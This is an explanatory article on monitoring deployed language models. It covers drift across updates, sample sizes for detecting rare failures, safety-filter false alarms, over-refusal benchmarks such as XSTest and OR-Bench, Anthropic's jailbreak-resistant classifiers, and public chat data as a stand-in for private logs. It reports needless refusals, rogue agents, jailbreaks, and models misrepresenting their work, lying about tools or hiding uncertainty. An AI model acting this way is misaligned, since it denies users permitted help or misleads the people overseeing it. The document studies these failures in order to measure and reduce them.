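Coding agents have a related problem with memory. When a session nearly reaches the limit of how much text the model can read at once, Codex has the model summarise the conversation and continue from the summary. According to Tibo, more and more sessions were doing this, and tests confirmed that performance falls with each summary. The team changed the process to avoid summaries of summaries and advised users to keep sessions short.

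Long conversations would contain more failures even without drift. If every reply has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure in 200 replies is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. To show that a model gets worse as a conversation goes on, a company has to compare the failure rate per reply at different points in the conversation.

### Variation within one deployment

Rates of misbehaviour vary a good deal between updates, as expected with so many causes at work. Williams and colleagues also tracked their 20 categories of misbehaviour in ChatGPT week by week. The median category varied more within one deployment than from one model to the next. Above the 75th percentile the reverse was true, so the largest changes tended to come with a new model.

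They warn that OpenAI also changed system prompts and made other adjustments during each deployment, so the variation isn't all due to users. Some of it is probably due to chance. The GPT-5 sample contained about 200,000 conversations over nearly 14 weeks. If the conversations were spread evenly, a failure with a rate of 30 per 100,000 would appear about four times a week, so two cases one week and six the next wouldn't be unusual.

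Still, the result is a reason to distrust simple comparisons before and after an update. If failures rise by a third in the month after a release, the new model may not have caused any of the increase.

### The cost of noticing

Suppose a company wants to know whether a failure has become more common, from 0.10% of conversations to 0.15%. For an 80% chance of detecting this with a two-sided test at the 5% level, it needs

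n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

graded conversations in each period, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. With p₁ = 0.0010 and p₂ = 0.0015, this comes to about 78,000.

If grading costs one cent per conversation, grading the two samples of 78,000 costs about $1,600, so traffic is a bigger obstacle than money for a small deployer. A product with 2,000 conversations a day needs 39 days to collect each sample, and its supplier may well change the model again in the meantime.

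The formula also assumes a perfect grader. If the grader catches every failure but wrongly flags 0.1% of good conversations, the requirement rises to about 141,000 because the false flags add noise. A company that tracks 20 categories, as OpenAI did, should also expect about one false alarm per comparison if it tests each category at the 5% level. With a perfect grader, a standard correction for this raises the requirement from 78,000 to about 149,000. The real requirement is often higher still, because many conversations from the same few users provide less information than the same number from different people.

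A fixed set of test questions needs far fewer answers because it compares answers to the same question. Kaplan could detect shifts of a few percentage points with a few hundred questions. He found that most of the noise came from the model's own variability, so adding questions improved precision more than a better AI judge would have. But a shift of a few percentage points on pointed questions and a rise of 0.05 points in ordinary use are different quantities, so one can't be used to estimate the other.

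### What each response misses

Companies and researchers have several ways of dealing with drift.

| Response | How it helps | What it fails to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | Keeps a product on one named model version | Serving faults, silent changes, changes in users |
| Regression tests | Repeat the same requests after every change | New kinds of request, faults on only some servers |
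| Canary release | Gives a change to a few users first | Rare failures, slow effects, clashes with later changes |
| Rollback | Restores an earlier version | Everything, until somebody notices a problem |
| Continuous monitoring | Grades samples of live traffic | Very rare failures, and those that graders don't recognise |
| Academic drift benchmarks | Repeat public tests over months | Private scaffolding and real users' requests |

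Pinning a model version is the simplest protection against a supplier's announced updates, and a deployer can do it without any data. But it postpones improvements, including better safeguards, and works only as long as the supplier keeps the old version running.

For regression tests, *RADE* (2026), a framework for managing deployed language models, recommends one permanent set of requests and a fresh set that reflects how use has changed. It measures drift between versions t and t + 1 as

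D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)],

the probability that a request x leads to a different type of outcome, such as a refusal instead of an answer. This would reveal a change that leaves the average score alone. It would miss an answer that changes from right to wrong, because both count as answers, so *RADE* advises grading correctness as well. A team also has to know how often one version disagrees with itself. When Chen and colleagues put the same opinion questions to GPT-3.5 twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers changed and 7.0% of the June version's. A team can't save effort by testing only the cases most likely to get worse, either. As its title says, *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no general way to pick them out.

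Unlike a comparison of two periods, a canary release gives both versions the same week's traffic, so world events and seasons affect both equally. The canary group still needs the 78,000 conversations calculated above, which takes 7.8 million across the whole product if the group is 1% of users. A canary release also catches only problems that appear right away. Anthropic's routing error was fairly harmless until an unrelated change three weeks later multiplied its effect.

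Rollback is most useful when nobody yet understands the fault. Anthropic could not reproduce the token-selection bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about a day, which is fast for a large service, but users had a great many conversations with the model in that time. Rollback does not help when the users or the facts have changed.

*ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's responses to questions from 21 existing benchmarks, some monthly and some daily. Chen and colleagues note that most of the shifts it reported were below 5%, much smaller than those they found, so the apparent amount of drift depends heavily on the choice of questions. Drift benchmarks and log-probability tracking show that independent researchers can study a supplier's updates without access to private data. With serving faults, they may see the symptoms but need the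 company to explain them.

In both of Anthropic's postmortems and in the Codex investigation, users complained before the company's own tests raised any alarm. Both companies responded partly by making complaints easier to use. Codex now links each report to the hardware that handled the request, and the team was soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day. Relying on complaints works for failures that annoy people, such as a coding agent losing track of its task, but much less well for flattery, which users tend to reward.

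## False alarms, needless refusals and the cost of safeguards

Users complain when a safeguard stops them from doing something harmless. In a large product this happens often, even if the safeguard is very accurate, because nearly everything it checks is harmless. A paper that tests a safeguard on a set with many harmful prompts will make these false alarms look rare. Safeguards also take time and computing power, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

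### Rare harm and false alarms

Suppose a company runs a filter, a separate classifier that reads each conversation and flags the ones that look harmful. The share of its flags that are right, known as its precision, is

precision = πt / [πt + (1 − π)f],

where π is the share of conversations that are harmful (the base rate), t is the share of harmful conversations the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags (the false-positive rate). Let t be 95% and f be 0.5%. The table shows how this filter does on 10 million conversations a day.

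| Harmful conversations | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 4,750,000 | 25,000 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 95,000 | 49,500 | 66% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,500 | 49,950 | 16% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 950 | 49,995 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95 | 50,000 | 0.2% |

The filter is equally good in every row. The top row corresponds to a balanced test set, but products are usually nearer the bottom. For example, GPT-5.4's rate of help with violent wrongdoing was about 16 per 100,000 replies. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, the filter can wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in 105,000 for half its flags to be right. Confirming a rate that low would take over 300,000 harmless test conversations with no false alarms.

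Published filters are a long way from this. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes one that wrongly flags fewer than 1.5% of harmless prompts on average, which could still mean 150,000 false alarms a day in this product. That average covers seven test sets, including programming and mathematics problems that the filter never flagged. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, it wrongly flagged about 3 to 6%, depending on the model it was attached to. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 filters, and one of the better balanced filters missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.11% of safe ones. TRACE's prompts are probably harder to judge than ordinary traffic, so that filter should raise fewer false alarms in a product.

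*StepShield* (2026), a paper on detecting AI agents that go rogue, does calculate precision, the share of alerts that are right. Its best detector catches 95.4% of rogue behaviour with a false-positive rate of 5.6%, and its precision is about 60%. That figure assumes a base rate of 8.1%, which the paper calls realistic but which comes from its own test set. If one task in 1,000 involved rogue behaviour, fewer than 2% of the alerts would be right.

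Mistakes in test labels make very low false-positive rates hard to measure. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that a notable share of its filter's apparent false alarms came from prompts about subjects like covert poisoning that the benchmark had labelled safe. The filter's makers were judging their own errors, but mislabelling would affect the results of even a perfect filter. If 0.5% of the prompts labelled harmless are in fact harmful, a perfect filter will appear to have a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

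### Reviewers, thresholds and second checks

If the company has people check all 50,000 flags, at two minutes each, the work takes about 1,670 hours a day and requires more than 200 full-time reviewers. They would find one harmful conversation in every 527 they read, and privacy rules may keep them from reading some conversations. If the filter blocks conversations automatically instead, it interrupts about 50,000 harmless ones a day. A company can also combine these responses. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a filter with public weights whose output helps determine whether to allow a prompt, block it, route it elsewhere or send it for review.

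Another option is to raise the threshold, so that the filter flags only conversations it scores as very likely to be harmful. This reduces false alarms, but the filter misses more attacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report this tradeoff in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which describes filters they built at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Most of the filters were probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text). At the threshold the team settled on, one design flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts and missed 8.6% of short attack prompts. At an earlier, higher threshold, it flagged only 0.21% of ordinary prompts but missed 16.7% of short attack prompts.

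In a day of 10 million conversations, 100 of them attacks, the stricter setting would avoid 49,000 false alarms and miss eight more attacks. It is therefore the better choice unless a missed attack is at least 6,000 times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be the case for an attack on a hospital's computers, though not for a request for a rude joke.

The team set the threshold by giving the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the missed-attack rate. In the same example, one percentage point is 100,000 conversations for false alarms but only one attack for misses. Under this weighting, one missed attack therefore still counts as much as 10,000 false alarms.

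False alarms also fall mostly on certain users. The same probe flagged 6.7% of harmless requests about cybersecurity, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a filter, flagged 14.1%. Kramár and colleagues considered this acceptable and gave such errors little weight. Input length can matter even more. One probe in their comparison wrongly flagged 1.1% of short ordinary prompts but 82% of very long ones, which averaged over 900,000 tokens. A researcher who tested it only on short prompts would have thought it nearly ready for use.

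A second check can remove many false alarms without missing many more attacks. Suppose the company runs a second filter, with the same error rates as the first, on the flagged conversations only. If the two make unrelated mistakes, 90 harmful and 250 harmless conversations remain flagged, and precision rises from 0.2% to 27%. But if one filter wrongly flags a harmless conversation, another is likely to do the same. If the second filter wrongly flags 10% of the first filter's false alarms, 5,000 remain and precision is below 2%. The two filters should therefore rely on different evidence as far as possible.

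Reserving the second check for uncertain cases also saves money. Kramár and colleagues used a probe for most prompts and ran Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the probe's result was uncertain. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) applies the same idea within a single probe, which does extra computation only on ambiguous inputs.

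### Needless refusal

A model can also refuse harmless requests without any filter. Researchers call this over-refusal. In post-training, developers reward a model for refusing dangerous requests. If few harmless requests in the training data use the same words as dangerous ones, the model can score well by reacting to the words instead of the meaning. A signal that measures only safety won't penalise unnecessary refusals, so the helpfulness signals must.

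*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. It also includes 200 unsafe prompts, because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. Without its original system prompt, it fully refused only 14%, so the system prompt caused much of the problem. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe prompts and all but one of the unsafe ones. A model from Mistral refused almost no safe prompts but complied with more unsafe prompts than any other model tested.

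By the following year, Llama 3 could answer nearly all of the safe prompts, according to *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers built a much larger test by having a language model write harmful prompts and rewrite each one into harmless prompts that still looked suspicious. Three other models voted on whether the rewritten prompts were safe. The resulting test has 80,000 prompts, including a hard set of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused.

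Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts mostly also refused more safe ones (rank correlation 0.89). Newer models generally refused fewer safe prompts than their predecessors. The hard set is a poor measure of refusals in ordinary use, because Cui and colleagues chose prompts that models had refused. Some of those refusals may also have been correct. The team calculated from base rates that up to 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote could be harmful. That would be about 1,400 of the 80,000 prompts, and models are especially likely to refuse those.

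For current models, the rate depends heavily on the subject. *BioFirewall* (2026) gave three Claude models a mix of harmless and toxin-encoding genetic sequences to screen.

| Model | Refused toxin sequences | Refused harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxin sequences as Sonnet 5 but less than a fifth as many harmless ones. A model can evidently cut needless refusals and keep most of its caution, despite the correlation in OR-Bench. The task is specialised, and all three models probably refuse far less in everyday conversation.

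Needless refusal can disable a safeguard. *GMP* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation, asked models to judge whether posts broke a set of rules. GPT-oss 20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, failed on over 90% of the items because it refused to judge them, usually by returning an empty answer.

A refusal rate that looks negligible on a benchmark can still lose a company customers. At a rate of 0.1%, a product that receives 10 million harmless requests a day would refuse 10,000 of them. Refusals also cluster by subject. Few people would mind them if they were spread evenly, but a laboratory that works with genetic sequences all day would find Sonnet 5 nearly useless for the task in BioFirewall, however rarely it refuses anyone else.

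### What Anthropic's filters cost

Anthropic has published detailed figures on the drawbacks of the filters meant to keep Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original two filters, one that checks the user's input and one that checks the model's reply. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a written "constitution" of forbidden and permitted topics. The aim was to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, especially ones that would work on nearly every question in a field.

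The team estimated that some 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for such a jailbreak in tests of a prototype. None found one, but the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The team then expanded the list of harmless topics, reset the thresholds and built the filters from a smaller model. A new version, limited to chemical weapons, cut the success rate of jailbreaks in automated tests from 86% to under 5%. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. With the prototype's constitution, the improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%, so part of the drop in refusals came from limiting the new version to chemical weapons.

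The 0.38 points amount to 19 conversations out of 5,000, and the true figure could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.55. Specialists would notice the filter much more. It wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test.

Sharma and colleagues estimated the computing cost from the prices Anthropic charges for its models. The conversations they sampled averaged about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output, so input made up 97% of the text the two filters had to process. Nearly all the extra cost came from having a second model process the same input as the main model. Users expect to see a reply as the model writes it, so the output filter has to assess unfinished text. The team chose a design for this filter that was simpler to run during a reply, although they had found a more accurate one.

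Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, say that these drawbacks made the system less practical to deploy. They compare it with three successors.

| System | Relative computing cost | Refusals on real traffic | Serious failures per million attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One filter that reads the reply together with the request | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
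| Small model first, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe first, then a larger model | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Reading each reply together with the request made the filter harder to fool but cost 50% more. The team then had a small model screen everything and pass about 10% of traffic to a larger one. If the larger model costs 1 unit per conversation and the small one a third of that, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the small model accounts for 77% of it. Replacing the small model with a probe removes almost all of that 77%, because the probe reuses activations that Claude has already computed. The probe passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to about 0.055 units, an eighth of what it was. Much of the earlier saving came from an ordinary engineering update to the larger filter, which cut its cost to a third before the team added any screening.

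*Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, cites Anthropic's estimate that the newer system adds roughly 1% to computing costs. This fits the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is about 0.8%.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own table lists 0.073% for the previous generation. Measured against that figure, refusals fell by about a third, and two of the intermediate systems did better. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers. The difference in serious failures may be due to chance, because testers found only one in 198,000 attempts against the final system and two in 226,000 against the single filter.

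The team measured the 0.05% refusal rate over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, running the filter without blocking anyone. In a product with 10 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 5,000 refusals a day. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, at most 100 of those refusals, or 2%, can be correct. The system also covers only one group of dangers, and a company that adds filters for others will add their false alarms too.

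OpenAI makes similar compromises, according to *Exstill*. It uses small, fast classifiers to decide what a slower reasoning model should assess. To avoid delays, it sometimes runs that assessment separately from the reply, so a user may see a harmful reply before the check finishes. OpenAI also says that monitoring GPT-6 Astra's tool use takes significant computing power. In any system that screens this way, the stronger check is never applied to what the first check lets through. If the first check misses 5% of harmful conversations, the whole system can catch at most 95%.

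### What papers should report

Sharma and colleagues hold that a safeguard must be fast and inexpensive and raise few false alarms, as well as resist attacks. There is a good case for academic papers to report all of these. A filter that blocks everything stops every attack, so a result on attacks alone means little. When Cui and colleagues tested published jailbreak defences, they found that many worked well but made models refuse far more safe prompts.

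The opposing argument is that today's budgets shouldn't limit research into what is possible. The prototype that refused 44% of traffic would have failed any practical requirement, but it gave Anthropic reason to think that filters could withstand determined attackers. About a year later, the company had a system that was much cheaper and refused very little traffic. A reviewer who insisted on an affordable method at the outset might have rejected the idea. University researchers also don't know a company's base rates or how much it is willing to spend.

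These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a paper can report how often a safeguard refuses harmless requests without having to keep that rate low. Sharma and colleagues published the 44% figure themselves. Researchers also don't need to know the base rate. If they report the share of harmful conversations caught and the share of ordinary ones wrongly flagged, a company can calculate the precision for its own traffic. Researchers can also estimate the share wrongly flagged fairly closely from public data. Anthropic set the thresholds for three of the systems in its comparison so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and those systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of real traffic.

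Some recent papers report such figures. The Anthropic and Google DeepMind papers give computing costs and false alarms on real traffic, StepShield calculates precision, and GMP gives the average delay and cost per item. Others rely on small tests of needless refusal. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) uses XSTest, which has only 250 safe prompts, to check how often its filter wrongly flags harmless prompts. On a test that small, a filter that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless prompts and one that wrongly flags 0.05% would both usually raise one false alarm or none. In a product with 10 million conversations a day, the first would raise 45,000 more false alarms a day than the second.

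## Who can see deployment data, and what researchers use instead

AI companies hold most of the records that show how their products behave in use, though even their own staff can't look at everything. Anthropic measured its filters on a month of real traffic, and OpenAI checked its forecasts against about 700,000 real conversations, but university researchers can't run either kind of test. Companies that build on someone else's model have their own logs but know little about the model itself.

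### Who holds which records

Strauss and colleagues list four kinds of records that only AI companies have: user conversation logs, safety incident reports, fine-tuning data and methods, and internal test results. Outsiders generally can't read a commercial model's raw reasoning either, although graders sometimes need it to tell a deliberate fabrication from a mistake.

| Record | Outside researchers | Deployers | Laboratories |
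|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a laboratory's own chatbot | Only those that users publish or donate | No | Most, within users' privacy settings |
| Conversations in a deployer's product | Rarely | Yes, unless a client's contract forbids it | Only as API contracts allow |
| Raw reasoning of closed models | No | Usually no | Yes |
| Weights and training data of closed models | No | No | Yes |
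| Incident reports | Published ones | Their own | Their own |
| What happened to users afterwards | Only through surveys | Rarely | Rarely |

Suppose a bank's assistant starts quoting customers an old fee. The bank can read every conversation where this happened, but it can't check whether the model picked up the old fee in training. Model suppliers disclose little that would help. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a score of 0 for explaining how it acquired the training data for o3 and o4-mini, two older models. The models' system card listed only broad sources, such as the public internet, partner companies and users.

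Laboratories see the most, but with gaps. Besides business accounts, API traffic and users who hadn't agreed to share their data, Williams and colleagues left out Temporary Chats (conversations that ChatGPT keeps out of a user's history), employees' conversations and Codex sessions from their main study. If a share e of all conversations is missing, the true rate of a failure is

r = (1 − e)r₁ + e·r₂,

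where r₁ is the rate in the conversations the company can study and r₂ the rate in the others. With invented values of e = 25%, r₁ = 20 per 100,000 and r₂ = 60, the true rate is 30, but the company would report 20. A larger sample wouldn't help, because it would leave out the same people. The gap could easily be this large for emotional reliance or self-harm, since people probably choose Temporary Chats for things they would rather keep private.

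### Measuring fairness without knowing who the users are

A common test of fairness compares a system's error rates for different groups, but companies often don't know which group each user belongs to. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267 more. Most methods for auditing fairness assumed that a team knew each person's race, sex or age, but many teams had this information only for whole areas, if at all.

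For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2021) asked 38 practitioners what makes it hard to collect demographic data. Legal departments worried about privacy and discrimination law, companies worried about how asking would look, and teams doubted that people would trust them with the answers. US law also generally requires lenders to ask mortgage applicants about their race but forbids them to ask people applying for most other types of credit.

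Some teams guess a person's group from a name or address instead. Suppose a system makes errors for 10% of one group and 20% of another equally large group, and the guesses are right 80% of the time. If the wrong guesses have nothing to do with the system's errors, the team will measure

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12% and 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%.

The measured gap is 6 points, but the real gap is 10. In practice, the wrong guesses may well be related to the errors, so the measured gap can be too large or too small. Both interview studies predate ChatGPT, but a chatbot company faces the same difficulty, perhaps to a greater degree, because people don't normally state their race before asking for help with a letter.

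### Why companies keep the records closed

Privacy is a good reason not to publish logs. In 2006, AOL released about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. Within days, New York Times reporters identified a widow in Georgia from her searches. People tell chatbots far more than they tell search engines. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) found personal details in 48% of translation requests in public chatbot conversations, often because users had pasted in a whole letter or document. Software that looks for names and addresses misses sensitive subjects such as drug use.

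Privacy is a weaker reason for refusing approved researchers who work on secure servers and take away only totals. Courts have already ordered broader disclosure. In a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to give the plaintiffs 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The publishers' lawyers obtained a sample that no safety researcher outside the company has been able to get.

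AI companies chose to sign the contracts that prevent them from sharing clients' data. A law firm or hospital has good reason to insist on such a contract, and would be right to leave a company that broke it. But AI companies could let business clients choose to join approved research, much as ChatGPT lets individuals choose whether OpenAI may use their conversations.

Companies also cite security. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors, while other information, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Security is a convincing reason to withhold model weights or a transcript of a jailbreak that still works, but a weak reason to withhold a table showing how often a chatbot encourages emotional reliance. Companies can also have a commercial reason to hide data that contains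 nothing dangerous. For example, a model's raw reasoning could help a competitor train its own model.

Fear of liability probably explains much of the secrecy but justifies little of it, since logs are most damaging to a company when they contain evidence that somebody was hurt. The legal risk is real; ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general described the intrusion at Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Strauss and colleagues think that companies will need some legal protection before they share data with researchers. If that protection covered only the act of sharing, injured users could still sue over their injuries. A broader protection could leave them worse off than secrecy does. The technical obstacles to sharing are shrinking, because many companies now use standard monitoring tools that record a product's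 behaviour in similar formats.

### WildChat as a stand-in for private logs

WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations with chatbots based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Zhao and colleagues offered the chatbots for free on Hugging Face between April 2023 and May 2024. In return, users explicitly agreed that the team could collect their conversations and publish them with identifying details removed.

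Researchers had little reason to expect these conversations to predict how a model behaves in ChatGPT today. The people who accepted the offer knew that strangers might read what they wrote, and they were using much weaker models than today's. About 67% of the conversations sampled in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) had at most two user messages. In 3% of them, the user wrote only a single greeting.

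Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, took about 100,000 WildChat conversations and had newer OpenAI models write the final reply, as in the company's deployment simulations. A grader based on GPT-5 checked the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. They then compared the resulting rates with those from at least about 200,000 private conversations per model. Williams and colleagues' paper includes a smaller version of the same test. As before, an error of 2 means the estimate is half or double the real rate.

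| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Overall accuracy | Average error 2.44 | 95% of estimates within a factor of 11 |
| Comparing models on one behaviour | Picks the better of two 63.9% of the time | Average rank correlation 0.57 |
| Average error on misalignment, grader sees reasoning | 2.5 | 3.6 |
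| The same, grader doesn't see reasoning | 3.1 | 4.0 |

Sheahan and Carroll note that the two sets of figures differ because they cover different models. In the paper, simulations based on recent private data were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. If an estimate of 20 per 100,000 were off by the average amount, the real rate would be about 11 or 35 per 100,000 with private data, and about 8 or 49 with WildChat. An outsider could use WildChat to learn that a model rarely misbehaves, but not to set a precise limit on the rate.

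Choosing between models is harder. Guessing would pick the better of two half the time, so 63.9% is a modest improvement. The rank correlation of 0.57 is more encouraging. Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models separately for each kind of misbehaviour, so the correlation can't come merely from some kinds always being more common than others. WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in ChatGPT, even though the old conversations contained none.

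Hiding the model's reasoning from the grader raised the average error in the paper less than one might expect, from 2.5 to 3.1, and the difference could be due to chance. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a model sounds more confident than its reasoning warrants.

### Where WildChat fails

Sheahan and Carroll single out six kinds of misbehaviour that they associate with agents: misrepresenting completed work, promising to work in the background, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. Errors on these six were about 37 times as large as on the other kinds.

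That figure is hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6 on misalignment, because six of the eight misalignment categories are the ones tied to agents. The most likely explanation is that the two figures are different kinds of average. If five estimates are off by a factor of 3 and a sixth by a factor of 300, the ordinary average is 52.5, but the geometric mean (the sixth root of the product) is only about 6.5. A few very large errors could therefore account for most of the 37. WildChat would still be no safer to use for agents, because an outsider couldn't tell in advance which estimates had those errors.

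This comparison probably makes WildChat look better than it is. The private data came from ChatGPT, where people do much less work with agents than in Codex, so errors could be even larger for a coding product.

Only OpenAI could validate the method, because only OpenAI had the private conversations to compare with. An academic who gets a rate of 20 per 100,000 from WildChat has to trust that the method still works, even as users' requests move further from those of 2023 every year. OpenAI's team also generated the replies with the company's own production safety software. Someone who calls the same model through an API may get a different system prompt and different tools, so their estimates could be less accurate than the published errors suggest.

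Williams and colleagues don't know whether WildChat works equally well for other companies' models, because all its conversations were with OpenAI models. They encourage other laboratories to run the same check. Any developer could also train on WildChat, either deliberately or by scraping it with other web data, and the resulting model might behave better on these conversations than on private ones.

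Sheahan and Carroll compared models across companies by running 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four laboratories and using GPT-5.4 to flag responses as misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates demanding multi-turn scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order.

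This agreement is surprising, because ordinary chats shouldn't reveal much about scheming. Perhaps models that behave well in small matters also behave well in large ones. Sheahan and Carroll raise the possibility that common faults, such as inventing facts or handling refusals badly, drive much of Petri's overall score, in which case the agreement would mainly show that both tests measure general quality. They also worry that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a judge from another company would have been a better check.

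### What laboratories publish about their own users

Some laboratories analyse their logs automatically and publish the totals. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes one such system at Anthropic. A model reads each conversation and notes features such as its subject. Software groups conversations with similar notes, and a model instructed to leave out personal details writes a short description of each group. The system discards groups that are too small and runs a further check for any remaining private information. Anthropic's analysts then see the groups and their sizes without reading the conversations.

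Clio recovered the mix of topics with about 94% accuracy in a trial on artificial conversations whose topics the team knew. It also helped with safety work by finding a network of accounts in real traffic that produced search-engine spam, which was hard to notice from any single conversation.

Strauss and colleagues objected that Clio covered people who use Anthropic's app but not business customers who use its API. Anthropic has since partly filled that gap by including API traffic in the September 2025 edition of its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude at work. OpenAI published a comparable study the same month. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) had models classify messages that no one on the team read. To test those classifiers against human labels, they used conversations from WildChat, which people could read. The team, which included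 a Harvard economist, also linked some accounts to information about users' jobs inside a secure system that released only totals. Academics can evidently work on private logs without seeing them if a company wants the collaboration.

Companies sometimes publish unflattering results. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used this kind of automated analysis on 1.5 million Claude conversations to look for cases in which the assistant might distort a user's beliefs or judgement. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but the rate had risen over time, and users rated conversations more highly when the potential for this harm was greater. Outsiders could not have discovered this from public data, and it supports the concern about training on thumbs-up clicks better than any simulation does.

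Outsiders can't check such numbers. Programmers have built open versions of Clio, so anyone can test the method on public conversations. But nobody outside Anthropic can rerun it on the same logs with different instructions, look at conversations the model may have misread, or see which analyses the company chose not to publish. Grouping also hides rare events. Suppose a system analyses a million conversations and discards groups below a hypothetical threshold of 1,000. A failure that affects 20 in 100,000 conversations would produce only 200 cases, so it would be discarded unless the company thought to search for it directly.

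### Experiments that need no permission

Researchers who study social media have found a way to run experiments without the platforms' cooperation. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Science, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 people who used X during the 2024 American presidential campaign. The participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed before it appeared. A language model scored the posts for eight kinds of antidemocratic or hostile partisan content, such as support for political violence. The extension moved these posts down the feed for some participants and up for others, and left the order unchanged for comparison groups.

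After ten days, people who saw less of this content rated the opposing party about two points warmer on a 0-to-100 scale, and people who saw more rated it about two points colder. The team compares this with roughly three years of change in American attitudes. They didn't need X's agreement to run the study.

The result doesn't necessarily conflict with the experiments that Facebook and Instagram ran with academics in 2020, which found no significant effect on hostility. Those experiments changed the whole ranking, for example by showing posts in chronological order, which altered many things besides partisan hostility. Piccardi and colleagues moved only hostile posts. The effect they found is also small and short-term, and their participants were volunteers who read X in a desktop browser.

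Working with a platform has its own risks. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in a 2024 letter to Science that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking to reduce misinformation during the 2020 experiments, so the comparison group wasn't seeing Facebook's usual feed. An extension doesn't remove this problem, since X can also change its ranking at any time, but the extension records what each participant saw.

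Using an extension to reorder a feed carries over to chatbots only in part, because a chatbot gives one answer instead of many posts. Researchers can instead build their own chat window on top of an API, randomly assign people to different system prompts, and ask them weeks later how they are doing. This gives researchers full control and complete logs, but participants know they are in a study, and the assistant lacks its usual memory, tools and history with them.

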